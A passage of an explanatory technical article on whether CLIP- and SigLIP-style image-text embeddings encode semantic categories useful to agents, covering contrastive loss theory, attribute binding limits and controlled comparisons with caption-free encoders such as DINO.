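# Do image-text embeddings carry semantic categories that agents can use?

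## Image-text contrastive training and the claim about concepts

An image-text embedding model consists of two neural networks, one for pictures and one for sentences. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training adjusts both networks until a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. OpenAI released the best-known model of this kind, CLIP, in 2021, and Google DeepMind followed with SigLIP in 2023. Engineers use the image network to sort photographs, give chatbots vision, and process camera images for robots and simulated agents (programs that choose actions).

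Many researchers expect the image embeddings to suit agents particularly well. They reason that captions are in human language, which sorts the world into useful categories, so the embeddings should already contain those categories. This argument depends on details of the training.

### The two encoders and the loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text to train CLIP (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Training it to predict only which caption goes with which image was far more efficient, so they used that task instead.

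An image encoder computes a vector for each picture, and a text encoder computes one for each caption. The model then scales every vector to length one, so only its direction matters. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two such vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Training runs on batches of N pairs, and for CLIP N was 32,768. The model computes the similarity of every image in the batch with every caption, which fills an N-by-N table. N entries belong to true pairs and the other N² − N, more than a billion, belong to mismatches. Write s_ij for the similarity of image i with caption j, and τ for a positive number called the temperature. The CLIP loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

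$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction uses a softmax to convert one image's similarities with all N captions into probabilities that add up to one, and gives the probability of the true caption. The right-hand fraction does the same for one caption against all N images.

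Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 with three captions, and the first caption is correct. At a temperature of 0.01, the exponents are 30, 25 and 10. The correct caption gets probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ + e⁻²⁰), about 0.993, and the image's share of the loss is −ln 0.993, about 0.007. At a temperature of 0.07, the correct caption's probability falls to about 0.65 and the loss rises to about 0.44. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training, starting from 0.07 and keeping it at or above 0.01.

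A low temperature therefore allows the loss to be almost zero even when the true pair's similarity is only 0.30, 0.05 above the nearest rival. A raw similarity means little by itself, because the loss depends on the gap between the right caption and the others in the batch.

SigLIP changes one step. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pair:

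$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

Here z_ij is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, t replaces 1/τ, and b is a learned offset. Training starts with t at 10 and b at −10, so a similarity of 0.30 scores −7, which strongly predicts a mismatch. This is a sensible starting point because only one pair in N is a match. Because each pair's term is independent of the rest of the batch, the loss needs less memory than the softmax, and it did clearly better in batches smaller than about 16,000. The supervision still comes entirely from captions.

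Both losses also treat every caption in the batch except an image's own as wrong. If a batch contains two photographs of car crashes, each one's caption counts as wrong for the other, however well it fits. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption "usually noisy and imperfect". It works slightly against placing all crashes close together in the embedding space.

### Text queries and linear probes

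CLIP can classify pictures without further training. The user writes one sentence per category ("A photo of a dog."), the text encoder embeds the sentences, and the classifier picks the category whose sentence is most similar to the picture. This kind of text query is usually called zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues got 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Wording matters somewhat, partly because a bare class name such as "crane" could mean the bird or the machine. Putting the label into the "A photo of a" sentence added 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded sentences added another 3.5. Agents can use the same method. In *CLIP-RT*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a robot controller that picks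 the motion sentence best matching the camera image and the instruction.

A linear probe uses labelled examples instead of sentences. The researcher keeps the embeddings fixed and trains a simple classifier on them, which can only score each category by a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Such a simple classifier can't learn much by itself, so high accuracy means that the embeddings already separate the categories. Radford and colleagues preferred probes for this reason, since retraining the whole network can hide the failures of the original training.

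Probes and text queries often give different results. A probe on CLIP's embeddings reached 85.4% on ImageNet, 9.2 points above the text query, and on most datasets the text query trailed by 10 to 25 points. So when a text query fails, the embedding may still contain the visual information, and the sentence may just have been a poor way to retrieve it. But a probe can succeed by using a direction in the embedding that contributes almost nothing to the similarity between two images, which would not help an agent that relies on those similarities.

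### Pooled embeddings, patch features and frozen encoders

The image encoder in most of these models is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares called patches. With 16-pixel patches, a picture 224 pixels on a side yields 196 of them. The network computes a vector for each patch, called a patch feature. The contrastive loss, however, needs a single vector for the whole image, called the pooled embedding. CLIP's vision transformers get it from a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches. The original SigLIP encoders have no class token and combine the patch outputs instead, a difference *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) had to work around. In both families the caption supervises only the pooled vector, and individual patches have no labels.

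Many robot policies take patch features as input. A policy is the part of an agent that maps observations, and often an instruction, to actions. In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how averaging these features affects a policy's success on twelve simulated kitchen tasks. With patch features from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, the policy succeeded 32.28% of the time. When they averaged the features from each camera view into one vector and retrained the same policy, success fell to 9.94%. With DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, it fell from 31.22% to 6.44%. They suggest that averaging can preserve what the scene is while losing the local detail that a grasp depends on.

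How much averaging hurts performance varies with the task. In *Patch Policy* (2026), switching one policy from averaged to patch features raised the mean number of objects it placed correctly in a cube-arranging task from 0.25 to 1.68. On LIBERO Goal, a different suite, averaged features did just as well as patch features. The difference seems to be how much precision the tasks require. These results also mean that a finding about CLIP's pooled embedding, the vector its training loss optimizes, need not hold for the patch features of the same network.

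Results also depend on whether researchers freeze the encoder, training only the policy, or fine-tune it, updating its weights along with the policy's. *Patch Policy* uses frozen encoders throughout, because this isolates what each encoder already provides and means the embeddings need to be computed only once. Still, the practical case for fine-tuning can be strong. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on two suites of tasks, every combination of encoder and suite improved, by 1.11 to 26.06 percentage points.

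The evidence conflicts on whether to freeze the vision encoder in policies built on large vision-language models. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), freezing it lowered the scores of three such policies by between 21 and 42 points on a simulated manipulation benchmark. In *MAPS* (2025), freezing it generally helped a policy called OpenVLA. Whichever works better, a fine-tuned encoder has learned from robot data as well as from captions, so its success is weaker evidence about what it learned from the captions.

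### Encoders that learned without captions

To credit captions with anything, one needs encoders that never had them. Two kinds serve as the usual comparison.

One kind of image encoder learns from ImageNet's labels, by picking the right category out of 1,000 for each training photograph. Its training gives it human categories but no sentences. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, object that such a label reduces everything in a picture to one concept from a fixed list. Radford and colleagues report a likely example of this problem, in which a probe on CLIP's features beat the best ImageNet model by 14.7 points at recognising German traffic signs. They suggest that ImageNet's single label for all traffic and street signs may teach a network to ignore the differences between them.

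Self-supervised encoders are trained without labels or captions. The main example is the DINO family, begun by Caron and colleagues. Their method uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. It takes several random large and small crops of an image and distorts their colours. The student processes all the crops and the teacher only the large ones. Training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output prevent the two networks from producing the same output for every image.

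This procedure uses no category names such as "dog" or "car". Yet Caron and colleagues could classify ImageNet pictures with 78.3% accuracy by looking up the most similar stored embeddings and taking a vote among their labels, and the network's attention maps traced the outlines of objects. Some of this success may come from ImageNet itself, whose collectors chose photographs to illustrate particular categories. Even so, finding that CLIP places dogs near dogs does not show that captions put them there, because similar groupings can arise without captions.

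Comparing published encoders does not settle the matter either, since they differ in much more than supervision. CLIP learned from 400 million web images and the first DINO from ImageNet. The newest models are even harder to compare because they mix training methods. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains over SigLIP in locating objects and in predictions for each part of an image. According to *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025), SigLIP 2 adds a caption-writing decoder, student-teacher self-distillation and the prediction of masked content, so its good results are hard to attribute to contrastive training. *DINOv3* (2025) classes SigLIP 2 with the "weakly supervised" encoders, meaning those that learn from loosely matched web text.

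### The argument from captions

In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) make the fullest case that agents can use the semantic categories in image-text embeddings. People use similar words for situations that look different but work alike, so a photograph and a cartoon of a car crash would both get the caption "a car crash". People also leave out irrelevant details. In Tam and colleagues' example, an agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states may stay forever in front of a television showing random static, because every frame is new. A person would caption each frame "a TV with no signal", so an agent that measured novelty by captions would soon move on.

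Contrastive training pulls each image embedding towards the embedding of its caption. Images with similar captions should therefore end up near one another, and the image encoder should keep the groupings of language even when no text is present. The underlying idea is that language "pre-packages abstraction", as *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it. OpenAI reported something similar after inspecting CLIP in 2021, saying that its highest layers organise images into "a loose semantic collection of ideas".

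This argument assumes better captions than those on the web. Radford and colleagues found that many photographs in YFCC100M, an older collection of 100 million, had an automatic filename as the title or camera settings as the description. Only 15 million had a natural-language title or description in English.

A deeper difficulty is deciding which details are irrelevant. Caption writers choose what to leave out with a human reader in mind. "A kitchen with white cabinets" is a good caption, but a robot can't learn from it whether the drawer is open. Tam and colleagues acknowledge that useful abstractions depend heavily on the task, since using a tool requires knowing what an object can do and navigating a building does not. OpenAI also warned that CLIP's abstractions may oversimplify. Leaving out details helps an agent ignore static, but it could also remove details the agent needs, such as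 the state of the drawer.

It helps, then, to split the claim in three.

The features are concept-level if they respond to what a thing is, regardless of style, viewpoint or colour. Testing this requires comparing the features for sketches, cartoons and photographs of the same things, both in image-text encoders and in encoders trained without captions.

The features are fine-grained enough if they separate inputs with small but important differences, such as two car models or an open and a closed drawer. Researchers also test whether the embeddings record which attribute belongs to which object, for instance by swapping words in a caption. Recognising concepts is not evidence that an encoder makes these distinctions. If an encoder gave every kitchen the same embedding, it could recognise kitchens perfectly, but an agent could not use it to tell whether a drawer was open.

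The features are useful for action if an agent that has them does better than the same agent with other features. Only experiments with agents can establish that. A policy may fail to use information that a probe finds easily, and a policy that needs mainly geometry may do well with features that have little to do with concepts. Usefulness may also depend on how the embeddings are used. Tam and colleagues did not give the embeddings to the policy, but used them only to compute an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching something new. An embedding too coarse to guide a gripper could still be good enough for computing that reward.

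## Theory: what matching images to captions rewards

According to the argument from captions, training will sort images the way language does. We can work out part of this prediction mathematically by finding the scores that minimize the loss.

### The score that minimises the loss

In a batch of N image-caption pairs, one caption belongs to a given image I. The other N − 1 belong to other images, so they are random draws from the whole collection, independent of I. Let p(c|I) be the probability that an image like I comes with caption c, and p(c) be how often c occurs overall.

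If caption j is the true one, the chance of seeing this particular set of captions is p(c_j|I) times the overall frequency of each of the others. Dividing by the product of all N overall frequencies, which is the same whichever caption is true, leaves p(c_j|I)/p(c_j). So the correct probability for caption j is

$$P(j \text{ is the true caption}) = \frac{p(c_j|I)/p(c_j)}{\sum_{k} p(c_k|I)/p(c_k)}$$

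CLIP's softmax has the same form, with e^{s/τ} where this formula has the ratio. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the correct ones, which requires

$$\frac{s(I,c)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(c|I)}{p(c)} + \text{constant}$$

Adding the same number to all of one image's scores leaves its softmax unchanged, so the half of the loss that matches one image against N captions allows a different constant for each image. The other half, which matches one caption against N images, allows a different constant for each caption. To satisfy both halves, the constant must be the same for every image and caption.

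The logarithm, known as pointwise mutual information, measures how much more likely the caption is given the image than on its own. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki et al., 2024) gives this result for the full CLIP loss with a very large batch. SigLIP's yes-or-no loss leads to the same logarithm minus log(N − 1), where N is the batch size. For a batch of 32,768, that offset is about −10.4, close to the −10 at which SigLIP's learned offset starts.

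Suppose a collection contains only photographs of dogs, from 100 equally common breeds, and every caption names the breed. The caption "a poodle" has probability 1 for a photograph of a poodle and 1/100 overall, so the ideal score is the log of their ratio, log 100, or about 4.6. For a photograph of a beagle, the ratio is zero, so the ideal score is as low as the model can make it. To produce these scores, the image encoder has to tell poodles from beagles.

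If every owner writes "my dog", that caption has probability 1 given any photograph and probability 1 overall. The ratio is therefore 1, and the ideal score is the same for every photograph. An encoder that gave every dog the same embedding would do as well as possible.

Suppose instead that one caption in ten names the breed. The ideal score for a poodle with "a poodle" is still 4.6, because both probabilities have fallen tenfold, but only a tenth of the examples now depend on it. Apart from a term for batch size, the lowest possible loss is minus the mutual information, which is the average of the logarithm over true pairs. In the toy collection this average is 4.6 when all captions name the breed, 0.46 when a tenth do, and 0 when none do. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes CLIP as a workable substitute for a lower bound on the mutual information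 between images and texts.

Matching images to captions rewards a model for encoding a visual detail only if that detail changes which captions the image is likely to have. The captions don't have to name the detail. If poodle owners mention the groomer more often than beagle owners do, encoding the breed helps the model a little even when nobody writes "poodle".

In the car crash example, a photograph and a cartoon have the same ideal scores only if people caption them alike, and someone posting a cartoon may well write "cartoon". To the extent that people do this, the loss rewards the encoder for keeping the two images apart. The same training can reward both a feature for crashes and a feature for drawing style.

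The loss also doesn't penalize an encoder for keeping details that captions omit. Two photographs with identical ideal scores for every caption can still have different embeddings, as long as the difference is at right angles to every caption's embedding. A linear probe could detect such a difference even though a text query couldn't.

For categories that captions do name, Uesaka and colleagues prove that, if the scores are ideal, a linear classifier built by averaging the caption embeddings for each category comes close to the best possible classifier of any kind. This requires that the groups of captions occur in proportion to the categories, and that the choice of wording within a group carries little other information about the image. If the scores differ from the ideal by at most Δ, the classifier's loss rises by at most 2Δ.

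Some error is unavoidable because embeddings of d numbers can produce a table of image-caption scores with at most d + 1 independent patterns, including the constant, and the real relationships between images and captions presumably have more. Uesaka and colleagues replaced each embedding with a weighted set of points, which allows richer scores. After training on 12 million pairs, average linear-probe accuracy on 13 datasets rose modestly, from 77.9% to 79.1%.

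### Recovering what image and caption share

The ideal score describes how images relate to captions, but it does not determine whether the image embedding contains recognisable factors such as shape and position. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) address that question in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, using a model of how image-caption pairs arise.

In their model, hidden variables fall into four groups. Content c is the same for the image and the text. Style s influences both, but may change between them. The remaining two groups, m₁ and m₂, affect only the image and only the text. One function produces the image from its variables and another produces the text:

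$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde{s}, m_2)$$

s̃ is the altered version of the style. Both functions must be smooth and reversible, so that each observation determines the variables behind it. Content must match exactly in every pair, and every style variable must have some chance of changing. The variables must be continuous, every combination of their values must be possible, and the encoders must output as many numbers as there are content variables.

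Daunhawer and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, encoders minimising the contrastive loss recover the content as a block, meaning that their output equals h(c) for some reversible function h. The output contains all of the content, but no style and nothing specific to the image or the text. The proof takes the limit of infinitely many mismatched pairs and measures similarity by squared distance.

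But h can mix the content variables together. Suppose the content is an object's horizontal and vertical position, and both encoders spread these positions evenly over a square. Both could also rotate each point within a disc in the square about the disc's centre, by an angle that shrinks to zero at the rim. Matching pairs would still coincide and the points would still be evenly spread, so the loss would be unchanged. The position would be fully recoverable, but no single direction in the embedding would give the horizontal coordinate. A linear probe would recover it poorly, while a more flexible classifier could undo the rotation. Daunhawer and colleagues state that their definition does not require finding individual factors.

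CLIP scores an image against a caption by the dot product of their embeddings, so each caption's embedding defines a direction. Ideally, an image's score along that direction tracks how well the caption fits it. This is weaker than having a direction for each concept, because the score for "a poodle" would also rise with a groomer's table in the image, if the table made that caption more likely.

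Daunhawer and colleagues also trained encoders on rendered scenes paired with descriptions. Each scene showed an object, such as a cow or a teapot, under a coloured spotlight. The descriptions always matched the object's shape and position, but matched its colour only loosely because their colour names came from one of three palettes, chosen at random. They never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour.

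The trained encoders captured shape and position well once the embedding had more than three or four dimensions. With more dimensions, they also captured the object's colour. They mostly discarded rotation, spotlight and background at every size tested, as the ideal score predicts. This matters for robots, which need an object's rotation, among other things, to grip it.

Web data fits the theorem's conditions less well. A breed that appears in one caption in ten is closer to style than to content, and nobody knows how many content variables a photograph has. The text encoder also retained some of the phrasing, which is a discrete choice and so violates the assumption of continuous variables. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that without a limit on the encoding's size, contrastive learning can encode any shared factor, including those that match between image and caption only some of the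 time.

### The small reward for binding

Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object. The ideal score reflects binding. People rarely write "a blue car and a red dog" under a picture of a red car and a blue dog, so the swapped caption should score lower than the correct one. But this distinction rarely matters during training.

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) quantifies this using a simplified loss, in which each image comes with its true caption and one wrong caption. The loss is log(1 + e^{−m}), where m is the true caption's score minus the wrong one's. With probability π, the wrong caption is a deliberate swap of the true one. Otherwise it is a random caption, which may by accident contain the same words as the true one. The chance of such a collision is π_impl.

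We can turn any scorer into a word-bag version by replacing each caption's score with the average over all captions made up of the same words. The word-bag version gives a caption and its swap the same score. Its disadvantage relative to the original scorer comes from two cases.

- The wrong caption contains the same words as the true one. The word-bag scorer gives them equal scores, so its loss is log 2, about 0.693. The original's loss is at least zero, so the word-bag scorer is worse by at most log 2.
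- The wrong caption contains different words. Say the original separates such captions by at least Δ, and its scores for captions with the same words differ by at most R. Averaging then moves each score by at most R, so the word-bag scorer still separates the captions by at least Δ − 2R, and its loss is at most e^{−(Δ−2R)}.

Weighting the cases by how often they occur gives Lo's bound:

$$L_{\text{word-bag}} - L_{\text{original}} \le (\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$$

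With a swap rate of 1 in 10,000 and the other terms set to zero, the bound is 0.0001 × 0.693, or about 0.00007. A training run could easily end with a loss more than 0.00007 above the lowest possible value for reasons unrelated to binding.

Lo shows that even reversing every pairing in a scorer raises its loss by only π times the original's average margin on swaps, again up to small terms. With an average margin of 2 and the same swap rate, the increase is 0.0002.

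The figure of 0.00007 shouldn't be applied directly to CLIP. Lo leaves open the case of many wrong captions, but notes that a swap anywhere in the batch would matter there. If each caption had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a swap, a batch of 32,768 would contain about three. The argument applies to CLIP only if accidental swaps are far rarer than that. Lo assumes they are in web-scale collections, which seems likely because most captions have no exact swap in circulation.

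More swaps help but may not be enough. In a companion study that Lo summarises, increasing π from 0 to 1 on captioned photographs raised accuracy on swap tests from 0.62 to 0.70.

### Whether two encoders can bind at all

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no training could fix this. They argue that a CLIP-like space that recognises the objects in a picture can't do any of the other things an ideal one would: bind attributes to those objects, represent their locations, and handle negation.

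Their argument about binding has two steps. They first ask where to place the embedding of a picture with two objects, and choose the point most similar to the two objects and least similar to all the rest. That point lies along the sum of the two objects' embeddings. Next, since a red car should stay close to other cars, they write its embedding as the car's embedding plus a small offset in the direction of the word "red". Adding up a red car and a black ball then gives

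car + ball + red + black

and a black car with a red ball gives the same sum. The two pictures coincide, so no score can separate them.

The requirements don't force either step. Recognising objects only requires that a picture score higher with the objects present than with those absent, and a whole region of embeddings satisfies this, including the sum. The offset for "red" also doesn't have to be the same for a car as for a ball. Kang and colleagues added random noise to the offsets and found that the two pictures' embeddings were still almost identical. But their condition only requires the similarity to be below 1, which almost identical embeddings satisfy.

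Lo uses published results in geometry to show that some placements meet all of Lo's versions of the requirements. Lo first arranges the single-object captions on the sphere so that a plane can separate any small set of them from the rest. Each set of objects then has an open region where image embeddings are more similar to those objects' captions than to any other single-object caption. The picture of the red car with the blue dog goes at one point in its region, and the picture of the blue car with the red dog goes at another. Each full caption gets the same embedding as its picture, so each picture has similarity 1 with its own caption and less than 1 with every other. This works for scenes of up to N/2 objects, where N is now the number of dimensions, so 512 dimensions are enough for 256 objects.

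Such a placement is a lookup table, and no network would need to learn it in that form. Lo also describes a more systematic code, which gives each object and each attribute a random list of +1s and −1s. The code multiplies the lists for "red" and "car" entry by entry, does the same for "blue" and "dog", and adds the two products. Because the multiplication comes before the addition, a scene with the colors swapped gives a different sum. For a scene of k objects, the correct caption scores about 2/k higher than the swapped one.

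In this code, the product of "red" and "car" doesn't resemble "car", so the embedding no longer shows which objects are present. Adding each object's own list to the sum fixes this but halves the margin on swaps.

The dispute therefore rests on different assumptions about the encoder. Lo proves in three lines that binding attributes to objects is impossible if the encoder only adds up its word vectors. Binding is possible if the encoder can combine attributes with objects before adding. Kang and colleagues' remedy avoids the issue by comparing every word with every image patch, instead of comparing one vector for the caption with one for the image.

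### Limits from nesting and similarity

Lo also derives limits that would remain if training did reward binding. One concerns nested descriptions, such as a red cup on a table beside a chair. Suppose an encoder builds a phrase by marking each part with its position, adding the parts and rescaling the result to length one, then repeats this at the next level up. If each phrase has b parts, every level divides the effect of a change below it by b. After D levels, the margin between a description and its swap is

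$$m(D) = 2b^{-D}$$

With two parts per phrase, the margin is 1 at one level, 0.25 at three and about 0.06 at five. As depth increases, interference between unrelated vectors eventually hides the margin. Lo estimates the greatest readable depth as roughly log N / (2 log b), which is 4.5 levels for 512 dimensions and two-part phrases. With the stricter detection threshold Lo used in simulations, the limit is 2 levels.

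The formula is exact when unrelated vectors don't interfere at all. For a finite number of dimensions, Lo's proof relies on one unproved estimate, that with high probability in each individual case, the entries of the combined vectors don't become too uneven as levels accumulate. Lo proves this only on average. Simulations agree closely with the formula. The limit applies only to encoders that combine phrases in this way. Another kind of encoder could memorise any finite list of nested captions. Lo leaves measurements on real text encoders to future work.

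The other limit comes from keeping similar captions close together. The neutral caption "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue" lists the colors and objects in "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" without pairing them. If both paired captions have a similarity of at least 1 − δ with the neutral caption, each lies within √(2δ) of it, so they lie within 2√(2δ) of each other. The scores that any unit-length image embedding gives them can then differ by at most 2√(2δ). The more tightly an encoder groups captions with the same words, the smaller the score difference it can use to represent binding.

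Lo tested whether this limit matters in practice by measuring the text encoders of 18 deployed models on 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. The table shows five of the models.

| Text encoder | Distance between caption and swap | Ceiling, 2√(2δ) | Share of ceiling used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN-base | 0.195 | 0.789 | 25% |
| CLIP B/32 | 0.237 | 0.936 | 25% |
| SigLIP-base | 0.303 | 1.019 | 30% |
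| SigLIP 2-base | 0.299 | 0.940 | 32% |
| NegCLIP | 0.320 | 0.916 | 35% |

All 18 fell between 25% and 35%, so these encoders could separate swaps about three times as far without losing any similarity to the neutral caption, and something other than this limit must be holding them back. NegCLIP, which had the highest percentage, is a CLIP model fine-tuned on swapped captions. That fits Lo's explanation that ordinary training offers too little reward for separating swaps. But NegCLIP also differs from the others in its fine-tuning data and in how much of its network could change during fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the swapped captions.

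The distance between two captions also limits how much any image's scores for them can differ. Lo compared this distance with the accuracy of 14 models on SugarCrepe, a benchmark of correct and subtly altered captions. The comparison covered the five of the benchmark's seven question groups in which the wrong caption swaps or replaces words, excluding the two in which it adds them. Groups with a larger average distance had higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99. However, that correlation rests on only five points, and the easier groups replace a word while the harder ones mostly rearrange the same words. Across models, average distance hardly predicted accuracy (a correlation of 0.07).

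### From ideal scorers to trained networks

These results describe the lowest possible loss, or what vectors could do in principle. Training finds some low-loss solution, but the theory doesn't determine which one. Lo lists this as an open problem. When two solutions differ by 0.00007 in loss, which one training finds may depend on the network's architecture, its starting weights or when training stops.

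The theory is more reliable about what training does not encourage. If captions never depend on whether a drawer is open, the loss does not reward an encoder for recording it. This does not mean the information will be missing, because the encoder receives the whole picture and the loss applies only to the pooled embedding. The drawer's state may remain in the patch features because nothing removed it.

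A network may not learn a distinction even if the loss rewards it, because rare captions contribute little to the loss and the embedding has limited capacity. Uesaka and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that two encoders can have the same mutual information between their embeddings and still differ in quality. How the information is arranged affects how easily a linear probe or a small policy can use it.

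The results on binding also apply more directly to some agents than to others. The controller CLIP-RT picks the motion sentence most similar to the camera image and instruction, so it depends on the scores that Lo and Kang and colleagues analyse. A policy that uses patch features never compares two captions, so a text encoder that confuses "red car, blue dog" with "blue car, red dog" need not affect it.

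## Controlled training: the same images with and without captions

If captions teach an encoder the distinctions that people write about, an encoder trained without captions should be worse at them. Comparing CLIP, which was trained with captions, to DINO, which was not, seems like an easy way to check. CLIP usually performs better as the image encoder in vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input.

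But the released CLIP and DINO were trained on different image collections, and CLIP's was far larger. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, counting repeats, CLIP trained on 12.8 billion images and DINO on 384 million. SigLIP trained on about 40 billion. CLIP's better scores could come from its captions or from training on 33 times as many images. To find out, researchers have to train both kinds of encoder on the same images.

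### The same ten million images

Liu and colleagues trained one CLIP and one DINO from scratch on 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images, and gave the captions only to CLIP. Both encoders were vision transformers of the same size, trained for 20 passes over the images with the same optimiser and learning rate. The researchers then trained linear probes on the frozen encoders of both these models and the released ones.

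| Linear probe accuracy (%) | CLIP, 10M images | DINO, 10M images | Released CLIP | Released DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Stanford Cars (models of car) | 74.7 | 54.1 | 80.8 | 61.2 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 | 74.9 | 71.0 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 78.7 | 80.7 | 89.7 | 83.2 |

When trained on the same images, CLIP and DINO performed equally well on ImageNet, so captions made no visible difference to general object recognition. On cars, CLIP was 20.6 points ahead. The released models differ by almost as much (19.6 points), which suggests that CLIP's extra images are not the reason for its advantage on cars. On flowers, the released CLIP beats the released DINO by 6.5 points, but that lead vanished when both were trained on the same images.

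Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help an encoder tell visually similar categories apart, but the flower result doesn't fit that rule. The ideal score from the theory suggests a narrower one, that captions help with the differences that affect what people write. People who post a photograph of a car often give its make and model, and probably fewer know the species of a flower. But Liu and colleagues did not count how often the captions name car models or flower species.

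To see how the two embedding spaces differ, they searched for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs with high similarity only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object, or the same written text, in different styles, while pairs with high similarity only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. This could also explain the car result, since one model of car comes in many colours.

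Of the results in these experiments, the pairs are the closest to the photograph and the cartoon of a car crash, and they support the idea that captions make features more concept-level. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists mostly of example pairs, and a cut-off of 0.8 may not be equally strict in both encoders. Liu and colleagues added two small numerical checks. Across images that each showed a different letter or digit, the average similarity was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO, so CLIP separated the symbols more. DINO separated simple patterns, such as grids and dots, slightly more (0.478 against 0.497 for CLIP).

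CLIP's advantage with written symbols also appeared in a VLM. Liu and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, trained the two versions identically, and tested them on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions. On questions that required reading text in the image, the CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version 40.0%. The CLIP and DINO versions scored nearly the same on the other questions: 46.2% each on general questions, 41.2% and 41.5% on reasoning, and 33.2% and 33.1% on documents and charts.

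This near-equality depended on the language model. When Qwen2 replaced Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, CLIP led on general questions by 57.9% to 54.0%, while its lead on reading text shrank to 3.8 points. CLIP's features apparently contained something useful for general questions that Vicuna couldn't use. The same could happen with a robot policy, so equal success with two encoders doesn't prove that they carry the same information.

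Changing the form of the language supervision made little difference. The average score in the VLM was 41.4% with the ordinary CLIP loss, 40.8% with SigLIP's loss, and 40.5% with a frozen, pretrained language model as the text encoder.

Even this comparison leaves some differences between the methods. DataComp contains only images that came with captions, which may suit CLIP. DINO also depends on random crops and colour distortion, while CLIP normally changes the images much less.

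### Captions as a substitute for image augmentation

An earlier paper, *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022), controlled these changes, known as augmentations. It compared CLIP with SimCLR, an image-only method with almost the same loss. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, flipping, blurring and recolouring it, then trains a network to match each copy with its partner among all the copies in the batch. CLIP matches a picture with its caption in the same way, so the caption can be thought of as another altered copy. Matching captions doesn't reward the network for encoding details the writer left out, just as matching recoloured copies doesn't reward it for encoding colour.

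Santurkar and colleagues trained CLIP and SimCLR with the same image network, pictures and augmentations. When they used CLIP's usual mild augmentations instead, average accuracy on other datasets dropped by 10% for CLIP and 50% for SimCLR. A comparison that doesn't match augmentations could therefore easily mistake an effect of cropping and recolouring for an effect of captions. The setups still differed because CLIP needs a separate network for text and compares each image with only half as many mismatched examples.

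The first comparison used COCO, a set of about 120,000 photographs with five captions each. Paid writers wrote the captions under detailed instructions to describe only the important parts, use at least eight words, and avoid proper names. After SimCLR and CLIP were trained on COCO, linear probes on 12 other datasets had an average accuracy of 56.0% for SimCLR and 57.5% for CLIP. CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when one of the five captions was chosen at random each time a photograph was used in training, instead of always the same one.

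Car models followed the same pattern. SimCLR scored 31.5%, CLIP with one caption 35.8% and CLIP with five captions 41.5%. The caption writers had to avoid proper names, so they can hardly have named many car models. Naming therefore can't be the only reason captions help with cars.

Ordinary web captions are written less carefully, and with few training images, CLIP did worse with them than SimCLR did without captions. Santurkar and colleagues used Conceptual Captions, which has 3.3 million images with heavily filtered descriptions from web pages, and YFCC, which has unfiltered titles from the photo-sharing site Flickr. When trained on 100,000 images from Conceptual Captions, CLIP scored 53.1% and SimCLR 55.9%. With 100,000 from YFCC, CLIP scored 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. CLIP needed about 200,000 images from Conceptual Captions, or 500,000 from YFCC, to catch up with SimCLR.

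Above those sizes, CLIP did better, and SimCLR gained little from more images. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that captions can help more than any number of additional images. However, they trained on at most 2 million images and never varied the size of their image network, a ResNet-50.

### Which captions help
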